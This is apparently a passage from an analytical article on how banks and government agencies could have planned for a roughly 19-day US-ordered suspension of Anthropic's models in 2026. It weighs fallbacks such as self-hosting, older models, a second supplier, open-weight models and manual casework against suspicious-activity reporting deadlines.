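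Neither a workspace nor a self-hosted sandbox would have kept the models running. A customer-run backend, which Anthropic didn't offer until November, would have preserved the session history and the agent's tools, but not access to the models, which Anthropic had disabled for all customers. A European server wouldn't have helped either, because the order depended on who used the model, not where it ran. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Austria responded by urging the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe, but an American company would have had to obey the order even with servers in Vienna.

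An ordinary availability guarantee wouldn't have covered the loss. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent allows about nine hours of downtime a year, but this suspension lasted nearly 19 days. Contracts also often excuse a supplier that stops because of a government order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to review how deeply they had built such models into their tools, and whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If a later order exempted American citizens, a bank might have to know which of its investigators could lawfully open a case with the agent.

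The simplest fallback in June was an older Claude model. That works when the government restricts one model but not when it acts against the supplier. According to MeriTalk, President Trump had earlier ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and the Defense Secretary had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued. Claude's return to public-sector security teams in GovCloud in November shows that the situation can change, but an agency can't rely on that when planning its benefit payments.

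A second American supplier helps the bank in a dispute over one company, but helps less if a policy covers the whole industry. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An open-weight model already on the bank's servers would keep running in either case. If the bank's harness can call that model, it makes a good backup, even if the bank prefers a stronger one for daily work.

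Going back to manual work is also an exit plan if the bank has enough people. Suppose a team closes 400 cases a week with the agent and 150 without it. A 19-day suspension would leave it about 680 cases behind. American banks normally have 30 days to report suspicious activity after they first detect facts that may require a report, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. A bank with no working fallback in June could have lost almost two thirds of the 30 days before the model came back.
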